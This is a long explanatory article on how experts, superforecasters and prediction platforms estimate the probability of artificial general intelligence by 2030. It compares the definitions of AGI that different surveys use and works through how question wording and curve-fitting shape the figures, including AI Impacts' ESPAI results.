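# The probability of artificial general intelligence by 2030: how experts and forecasters are asked, and what they answer

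## What a probability of AGI by 2030 states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and informed people disagree on whether it is a year or several decades away, and on whether present methods lead to it at all. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public how likely AGI is by some date, or in which year they expect it, and published the answers. The date is often 2030, which means 31 December 2030 unless a forecaster sets another day.

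Estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the answers of the median expert on its standing panel imply roughly a 20% chance that by 2039 a commercial system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The implied chance by 2030 is lower. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

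Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, requires more ability by an earlier date than the panel does, yet gives a higher probability. The panel's definition also limits the price and requires commercial sale, but differences in definition alone probably can't explain the gap.

### A number that somebody gives

Each of these figures is an elicited probability, a number that a person gives when asked how likely an event is. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting fires among thousands of similar houses, but nobody has a set of similar worlds in which to count arrivals of AGI. "20% by 2030" is therefore a measure of how strongly someone believes that AGI will arrive by then. The usual way to make this precise is to imagine a bet. Someone who gives 20% should think £20 today a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives by 2030, ignoring interest and any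 change in the value of money after AGI.

We can judge forecasters by their calibration, meaning whether the events they call 20% likely happen about one time in five. This check isn't available for AGI because, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred. They add that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to a long-term, vaguely defined one.

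The outcome in 2030 will only partly settle which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 60% and another gives it 5%. If AGI arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 60 to 5, or twelve to one. If it does not, the evidence favours the second by 95 to 40, or only about 2.4 to one.

The meaning of a probability also depends on the event it refers to. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an error of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress. The organisers' write-up then presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter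 of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, should answer 25% to the survey question, even though they think the probability of rapid progress is close to zero.

### Why a median year is not enough

A forecaster's probabilities of AGI by 2028, by 2030, by 2035 and so on, plotted against the year, form a cumulative curve. The curve never falls, because AGI that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. It can level off below 100%, for example at 90% if the forecaster sees a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AGI. The median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, and headlines usually report only that year.

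Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Bob, both have a median of 2040 for AGI. Ann thinks of AGI as a large engineering project whose remaining parts will each take years, so her cumulative probability follows a stretched S-shaped curve. It is only 2% by 2030 and 15% by 2035, then climbs steeply through 50% by 2040 to 85% by 2045, and is close to 100% by 2050.

Bob thinks that present methods are either nearly sufficient, in which case AGI comes soon, or missing something basic, and nobody knows how long that would take to find. His probability of AGI rises quickly to 30% by 2030, then more slowly to 42% by 2035, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2055, and it may never exceed 85%. Both forecasts give 50% by 2040, but Bob's probability for 2030 is fifteen times as high as the other.

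Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in each coming year, provided it has not arrived already. A median of 2040, fourteen years off, then means a chance of about 4.8% a year, or about 18% (1 − 0.952⁴) by the end of 2030. Bob's 30% requires an average of about 8.5% a year through 2030 and about 3% a year over the following decade. Ann's 2% requires about 0.5% a year through 2030 and 6.5% a year after that. All three are consistent with a median of 2040, which rules out only probabilities above 50% for 2030.

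This is why careful forecasters publish at least one more point on the curve, often the year in which it reaches 25%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. The same survey gave 25% by the early 2030s. Its curve is therefore closer in shape to Bob's than to Ann's, with the first 25% of the probability falling within about ten years and the next 25% spread over about fifteen more.

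### The cut-off date

"By 2030" is ambiguous. Some forecasters mean before 1 January 2030, and others mean by the end of that year. The difference hardly mattered when 2030 was fourteen years away. From December 2026, the window is about three years under the first reading and about four under the second, which is a third longer. If someone thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, their probability of AGI by 2030 is 27% under the first reading and 34% under the second.

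An extra year adds more probability when the curve is steeper. In February 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Between those dates, each year added to the deadline raises the probability by an average of about six percentage points.

The day on which people answered matters too. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gave about 28% by 2030 in 2023. Readers who quote that figure now are quoting a forecast that had more than seven years to run, of which only about four are left. If F(t) is the forecaster's cumulative curve, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance left for 2030 is

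(F(2030) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026)).

Suppose Samotsvety had put 10 of its 28 percentage points before the end of 2026. If AGI had not arrived by then, the remaining chance would be 18/90, or 20%. The estimate would fall only because time had passed. News has mostly pushed estimates up instead, and every group that 80,000 Hours reviewed had shortened its timelines in recent years.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

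Some probabilities apply whatever happens. Others apply only if something else happens first, and people often drop the condition when they repeat the number.

The panel figure above is a good example. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked *when*, supposing that this does happen, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To remove the condition, multiply:

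P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI this century) × P(AGI by year t, if AGI this century).

That gives 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Without the condition, then, the much-quoted "AGI by 2050" becomes about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of everyone's products, but it is close enough to show that the probability for 2030 must be well under 20%.

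Lifland and colleagues expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional probability also depends on the chance of a slowdown and the chance of AGI if one happens. For example, if AGI by 2030 has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

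The condition might not hold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the probability of the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and notes that agreed pacing or an outright pause would lengthen these timelines. Lifland and colleagues use their own forecast to argue for a pause. If governments and companies took that advice and 2027 passed without the milestone, the forecast would be untested rather than wrong.

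Surveys of researchers use a milder condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, prefaces its forecast with "If science continues undisrupted". Sarma and colleagues largely assume, in the background, that present investment and growth persist, though they allow that a new "AI winter", a long lull in research, remains plausible. Each condition excludes futures in which AGI comes late or never, so the same person's probability for the same date will normally be higher with the condition than without it.

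### Who gives the numbers

80,000 Hours concludes that "there are only different groups of experts with different weaknesses," but the groups also have different strengths. Surveys of researchers reach the most people who build the technology. The latest survey by the research group AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They answered in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. A standing panel such as LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can see who has changed their mind. Superforecasters are people who have scored high for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that are settled within about a year.

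Many volunteers enter forecasts or trade on outcomes on platforms and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Manifold. The sites combine their input, and the combined forecast moves within days of a big model release. Forecasters who build models, including Lifland's group, project measured trends in computing power or AI ability until they cross a threshold. Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else does, but having products to sell may influence their forecasts.

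### Why 2030, and what people do with the answer

The year 2030 serves as a test date partly because it is a round number and partly because of forecasts by AI company leaders. According to 80,000 Hours, in January 2025 they were saying AGI was two to five years away. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues found some of them saying one to four years. Both ranges end around 2030, so their claims can be tested then.

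In his March 2025 essay "Will we have AGI by 2030?", Benjamin Todd argued that four things would continue to drive AI progress through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, longer computation before a model answers, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that they have done so so far, and that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

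The inputs look less secure after that date. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up all the good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If that is right, by 2030 fast growth will either have led to AGI or started to run into limits. In the government-backed *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also look ahead to 2030 and call it plausible that progress by then will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

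The probability of AGI by 2030 matters to policymakers because they face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the US policy research organisation RAND, sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They consider government expertise, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination worth paying for whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if the date is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense mainly if it is far off. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

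Suppose a policy that does depend on the date costs $1 million and saves $10 million if AGI arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. It is worth adopting at any probability above 10%, so disagreement over whether the probability is 20% or 60% doesn't affect the decision. If the policy saves only $3 million, the threshold is 33%, and it is worth adopting at 60% but not at 20%.

Sarma and colleagues would prefer that planners stop debating the precise figure and prepare for AGI as defence staffs prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, even if they think it unlikely. They add that a decisionmaker learns little from a bare "20 percent chance" about whether any action would change it, so forecasters should ask how different investment or diplomatic choices would affect when AGI arrives.

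The advice about conditional questions seems right. Planning without a probability works for preparations with small downsides and much less well for those with large ones. The RAND researchers themselves list compliance burdens that favour large incumbents and research that never gets done as downsides of over-preparing. Planners who attach no probability to a scenario have no way to decide how much of this to accept.

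Their partial answer is to tie a change of course to observable events. If AI systems autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, or automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind a late date. They concede that on the shortest timelines there may be little time to adjust in this way.

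## What each question counts as AGI

Forecasters don't agree on what would count as AGI, which matters to anyone who plans to change course when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. One uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", from OpenAI's charter. Another, "transformative AI", means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Two forecasters with different definitions of AGI can give opposite answers and both be right. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 may mean only that a capable system will exist by then. An economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may expect the same system by 2030 but allow businesses another fifteen years to reorganise around it. American factories, for comparison, took two to four decades to get sectorwide productivity gains from electricity.

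### Every task, or every occupation

One of the two targets in the AI Impacts survey of researchers is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

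This definition is demanding. HLMI has not arrived if machines can do everything except one task, such as rewiring an old house. "More cheaply" excludes a machine that can do every job but at twice the wage, and "unaided" excludes one that needs a person to check its work. But the definition doesn't require anyone to deploy the machines. In the same survey, a narrower task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could automate it within a year if it chose to.

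Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The exemption for jurors and the instruction about feasibility apply here too, but the assumption about undisrupted science does not. Respondents also go through more steps before they estimate when FAOL will arrive. They first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated.

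Neither target has a judge. These are survey questions, and nobody will ever have to rule on whether HLMI or FAOL has happened.

### Targets that people will judge

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The human standard is 2025 performance, so professionals who get better with AI's help don't raise it. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a tax adviser costs $60 an hour, an AI adviser at $300 an hour is within the limit, whereas under HLMI it would have to cost less than $60.

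The 90% clause also allows LEAP's AGI to leave a tenth of the tasks in every office job to people. The word "every" makes the definition stricter, since failure in one profession disqualifies a system.

A majority of the panel decides whether a system has met these criteria, so each panelist has to predict both what AI will do and how the other panelists will judge it.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring 2026 wave describes the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter because it compares the system with the best human instead of the 90th percentile. It is looser because it has no cost limit, and because a system could fail at an entire profession and still do the vast majority of tasks. The post does not reconcile the two versions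 or make clear which one panelists saw. The main text's version is the better one to use for the panel's figures, since it appears beside them as the definition behind the question, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about what the experts' dates refer to.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked its 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters, for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. This makes the question easy to resolve, since Bostrom either makes such a statement or does not. But the forecast then depends partly on how demanding Bostrom's standard is and whether he changes it.

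### Checklists

The XPT also asked by what date developers would have trained, tested and made publicly known a single AI system that met four criteria. Hadshar's write-up of the tournament's AI timelines, produced with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the criteria. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by conversation. It must also answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

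Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions of this type. For a "weakly general" system, a single unified system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
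- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

For the full version, a unified system has to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
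- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and at least 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level APPS problems with its first answer.

The XPT's list is close to a mixture of these two, with the model car left out.

None of the eight Metaculus items tests whether a system can do a job. Sarma and colleagues think this is inherent in the format, because a platform has to narrow its criteria to ones that somebody can check. They expect narrower criteria to be easier to meet, and so to produce earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. That seems right for the weakly general version. The model car requirement has the opposite effect, because a system could do all office work and still fail if it had no hands.

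A platform can also avoid defining AGI. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2025) resolved "no" based only on companies' public statements. Such a rule is easy to apply, but the result depends as much on what companies choose to announce as on what they have built.

For its January 2023 forecast, Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts on various topics. A chatbot that passes for an ordinary person in conversation could fail this test badly.

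### Replacing researchers, matching experts, matching anyone

The AI Futures Project's two milestones concern what AI could replace. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition doesn't mention cost, but a company making that choice would consider it. The SAR milestone covers only one occupation, but an important one, because AI that does AI research could speed up all later progress.

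Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so they mean cognitive tasks. According to Sarma and colleagues, TED-AI can also adapt to new situations and learn new skills, and it is compared with specialists at their own specialities, given adequate resources. A system can count as TED-AI even if the company that builds it doesn't sell it.

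Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a much lower threshold. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. An agent that fails at something most people manage does not qualify, even if it has exceptional ability in one field. Legg treats AI with the full range of human cognitive ability, including what the most gifted people achieve, as a later stage.

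### Attempts to measure it

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed in 2024 to replace a single threshold for AGI with levels. They rate a system on its performance relative to people and on its generality, meaning the range of non-physical tasks it covers. For performance, "emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at least the 90th, "virtuoso" at least the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. A system can be superhuman at chess and have no general ability. They rate the autonomy that users give a system on a separate scale.

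The levels make it easier to say what somebody means by AGI. LEAP's target is close to "expert", with conditions on price and availability. But the scheme has no agreed set of tests and no official scorer, so assigning a level takes judgement. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. The online analysis *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) places the leading models of early 2026 in the "competent" band.

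*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and co-authors in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI in ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on decades of mental testing. Sarma and colleagues report total scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with long-term memory among the severe weaknesses.

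Each domain counts for at most a tenth of the total, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics gets no more credit there than one that matches an educated adult. Hendrycks and co-authors exclude physical ability and specialised professional knowledge. In a passage that appears on the market page *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, they call the result "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and say it does not directly predict automation.

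That market requires a score above 95%. A system with full marks in nine domains and half marks in the tenth would score exactly 95% and miss the threshold. The passage also says that anyone can assess by hand whether an AI solves the tasks, which makes the definition more robust than a fixed dataset but leaves more room for argument near the threshold.

### The definitions side by side

| Target | Physical work? | Human standard | Cost limit | Ability or use | Who decides |
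|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, on a plain reading | "Human workers", every task | Cheaper than people | Ability | Nobody |
| FAOL | Yes | "Human workers", every occupation | Cheaper than people | Ability | Nobody |
| LEAP's AGI (main text) | No | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost | On sale | Majority of the panel |
| XPT, Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | A statement | Nick Bostrom |
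| XPT, four criteria | No | Test results | None | Publicly known system | Test results |
| Metaculus, weakly general | No | Test results | None | Publicly announced system | Metaculus, from test results |
| Metaculus, full | Yes, one model car | Test results | None | Publicly announced system | Metaculus, from test results |
| SAR | No | Best human AI researchers | Only through the company's choice | Ability | The forecasters |
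| TED-AI | No | Top experts, virtually all tasks | None | Ability | The forecasters |
| Minimal AGI | No | Typical person | None | Ability | Nobody |
| Hendrycks score | No | Well-educated adult | None | Ability | Test scores |

### One imagined system

Suppose a company releases a system in 2029 that is superhuman at mathematics and coding. It converses well and has broad knowledge, but it is unreliable when left to do office work for a month, losing track of what people agreed and repeating finished work. It costs ten times as much as an office worker and has no robot body.

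HLMI and TED-AI have clearly not arrived, because the office work alone rules them out, and HLMI also fails on cost. FAOL has almost as clearly not arrived, but it requires only that somebody *could* build the machines, so a respondent who thought this system would soon design a good robot plumber might say FAOL was close. LEAP's main definition fails on both office work and cost. Under the footnote's wording, the price would no longer matter, and the result would depend on whether month-long work is a small enough share of all tasks. I think minimal AGI fails too, since it is reasonable to assume that most people can keep track of an office job for a month.

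 The full Metaculus question stays open because nobody has seen the system build a model car.

The system would probably meet the XPT's four criteria and those of the weakly general Metaculus question. Neither set requires anything longer than a two-hour conversation or 100 hours of a video game, and neither limits cost. The system's Hendrycks score would probably fall short of 95%, because its brilliant mathematics would count for only one domain in ten and its trouble with month-long work suggests a weak long-term memory.

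It is unclear whether this system would meet Bostrom's definition. The SAR verdict depends on whether the lapses in office work also affect research projects that run for months. If they don't, a company might well prefer the system to the best human researchers, because its price is modest compared with their salaries.

So two forecasters could both have said "60% by 2030", one about Metaculus's weakly general system and the other about TED-AI, and this system would count as the predicted event for only one of them.

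### What wording does to answers

The largest known effect of a question's target on the forecast appears in the AI Impacts survey, which asks about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when they can do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. In the latest round it was 56 years (2042 and 2098), and according to Portfolio, the researchers still don't know why it is so large.

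In the 2023 answers, the probability of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and that of FAOL in 2037, so the probability for 2030 is above 10% under the HLMI wording and below 10% under the FAOL wording.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations. Respondents may expect disruption to science, which only the HLMI question tells them to ignore. Thinking through particular occupations may make automation seem harder. Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also estimate when machines will be adopted, despite the instruction not to.

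Some evidence counts against the explanation about physical work. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. It is more plausible that respondents misread FAOL as requiring adoption, because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

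AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers. That would stop people from quoting only the earlier date, but averaging two contradictory answers doesn't show which one respondents believe.

The XPT gives a smaller example. Superforecasters gave a median probability of about 21% that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour or were transforming the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median for this was 13% by 2070, lower despite the extra twenty years. The experts' medians were 45.5% by 2050 and 25% by 2070.

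When the definition was a year in which world economic output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, the superforecasters' median probability by 2070 fell to 3.8%. Besides the difference in wording, about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion between forecasters.

A loose definition can lead some respondents to say that AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-qualified person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3%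 expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so about two-thirds think it exists or will within five years. Only 3.9% said that it was impossible.

"A wide range" could mean fifty tasks or nearly all tasks, and the definition sets no requirements for price, reliability or task length. The imagined system of 2029 would easily satisfy it. LEAP's median expert is far less confident even about 2039, but the two groups of respondents differ, as do the definitions. The 22.3% is 23 of 103 respondents, and a different sample could easily have given 15% or 30%.

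Other answers in the same poll suggest that respondents did not share one idea of AGI. Just over half said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4%, or 20 people, said that present methods are enough. So at least three of the 23 who think AGI already exists did not say that present methods are enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the claim that AGI already exists as a sign that people still disagree over its definition.

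### Whether "AGI" is still a usable term

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI". The Cybernews poll supports their doubts. Specialists looking at the same systems disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived or needed a breakthrough, so readers learn little from a headline about its arrival.

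A second argument is that AI abilities are uneven. A system can be far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others for years, so it may not become generally capable at a single moment, as the term "AGI" suggests it would. Any date for AGI then depends on which weaknesses the definition allows.

The term may also be a poor basis for decisions about safety and regulation. Sarma and colleagues note that systems short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, and that several AI companies therefore tie their safety measures to specific abilities. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* cites Bloomberg Law on how vague definitions complicate regulation.

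A question with a precise threshold doesn't depend on what "AGI" means. LEAP's question means the same without the word, because its percentiles and cost limit define what counts, and the HLMI question doesn't need the word either. The XPT's Bostrom question would lose its meaning without it, because the existence of AGI is all that Bostrom would be affirming.

I think this reply succeeds for reading a forecast and only partly for settling one.

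## How surveys of AI researchers yield a probability for 2030

The HLMI and FAOL dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Each time, it contacted people who had recently published at leading AI venues. None of the 2023 questions about HLMI or FAOL mentioned 2030. Respondents either gave probabilities for dates ten or more years ahead or said how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Analysts then turned the answers into a cumulative curve, which gives the probability for 2030.

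For HLMI, the 2023 curve passes through 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between the first two points gives about 18% by the end of 2030. The result could be 18% even if few respondents had a probability near that in mind, because it depends on which version of the question they saw and how the analysts combined the answers. Other defensible choices give figures as low as zero.

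### The four rounds

| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates are the ones Portfolio lists. For the 2022 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060 instead of 2059, but it also puts that forecast 37 years away. The difference is probably rounding, since 37 years from the summer of 2022 is mid-2059.

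The median forecast for HLMI changed little between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved about thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023, adding three conferences and a journal to the two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, whose authors it had invited before. But respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues can't show how the median changed between 2016 and 2022, because it reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes.

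For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It removed people it had invited by mistake and published the results from the remaining 1,580 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The 2042 median gives a rough probability for 2030 if the 2024 curve has the same shape as the 2023 curve, compressed in time. In 2023 the 20% point was eight years away, a third of the 24 years to the 50% point. In 2024 the 50% point was 18 years away, so the same ratio puts the 20% point six years away, around the end of 2030. This is an estimate, not a published result, but the same method would have worked fairly well one round earlier. The 2022 curve reached 10% after seven years and 50% after 37. Compressing it to a 24-year median puts the 10% point at four and a half years, compared with four in the 2023 answers.

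On the compressed curve, about 7 of those 20 percentage points fall before the end of 2026. HLMI has not arrived, so a respondent who had learned nothing else since would now say 13/93, or about 14%.

### What a respondent sees

The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, this is deliberate, because mentioning dangers might attract worried people and put off others. AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders. Before launch, it asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, to find out how they understand each question.

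The survey has too many questions for one sitting, so each respondent gets a random selection. Two random draws affect the questions about the date of human-level AI, and one of them determines how time is framed. Half of the respondents get the fixed-years version, in which they estimate the probability of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the last interval is 50 years. The other half get the fixed-probabilities version, in which they estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent gets the same version throughout, to avoid confusion.

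The other draw decides the target. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

Because the versions are assigned at random, the four groups should hold similar views on average. A large difference between their answers must then come from the version of the question each group was asked.

### Four answers for 2030 from one population

Tom Adamczewski published the median answers for each version in his 2024 reanalysis of the survey for AI Impacts. The last column gives the figure for the end of 2030 derived from each median.

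| Version (2023) | Median answers | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 16% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 7% |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 2% |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 | 0% |

October 2023 to the end of 2030 is about 7.2 years. In the first row, that is 2.2 years past the 10% point. The probability rises 40 points over the 15 years after that point, so the result is 10 + 40 × 2.2/15, or 16%. In the second row, the probability rises from 0% to 10% over ten years, which gives 7% after 7.2 years. In the third row, the same rise takes forty years, which gives 2%. In the last row, the median respondent gave a 0% chance for 2033, so the result for 2030 is also 0%.

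None of the four rows is one person's forecast. Each median comes from ranking the answers to one question, and the person in the middle of one ranking may be near the edge of another. Suppose three researchers reply to the fixed-probabilities version. Ann answers 2 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 30 years for a 50% chance, Bob answers 5 and 6, and Carol answers 20 and 40. The medians are 5 years and 30 years, which combine Bob's first answer with Ann's second. The combined row looks like the forecast of a typical researcher who shares Bob's early 10% date, but Bob thinks HLMI will probably arrive within a decade and the row puts the 50% date at 30 years.

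Even with that caution, the table shows how much wording matters. For HLMI, switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years more than halves the figure for 2030. The effect remains after curve-fitting and averaging. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those given fixed years. AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

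The question format also affects answers about single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median respondent to the fixed-years version gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who got the fixed-probabilities version named an earlier year for the 50% point.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the fixed-probabilities version gives doubters no direct way to express their view. It asks for the year in which the chance reaches 90%, which assumes there is such a year. Someone who thinks the event will probably never happen can only enter a huge number, and some did. The average answer for a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, so at least one respondent must have given a figure at least that large. The fixed-years version lets the same person enter 0%. Its dates may also lead people to give later answers by suggesting that twenty or forty years is the normal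 range to consider. Both explanations are guesses, and neither would establish which version better reflects what people believe.

### From three points to a curve

A respondent who gives 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50 has told AI Impacts nothing directly about year seven. To fill in the years between, analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the probability of arrival around year *t* is proportional to

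t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ).

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve. At *k* = 1 the chance of arrival is greatest at the start, and larger values move the peak later. θ sets how far the curve stretches along the time axis. A program adjusts both numbers until the cumulative curve passes as close as possible to the three answers.

For the respondent above, *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fit well. The curve gives 10% at year 5, 50% at year 20 and 88% at year 50. At 7.2 years it gives 16%, the same as the straight line, so the table's crude interpolation makes no difference in that row.

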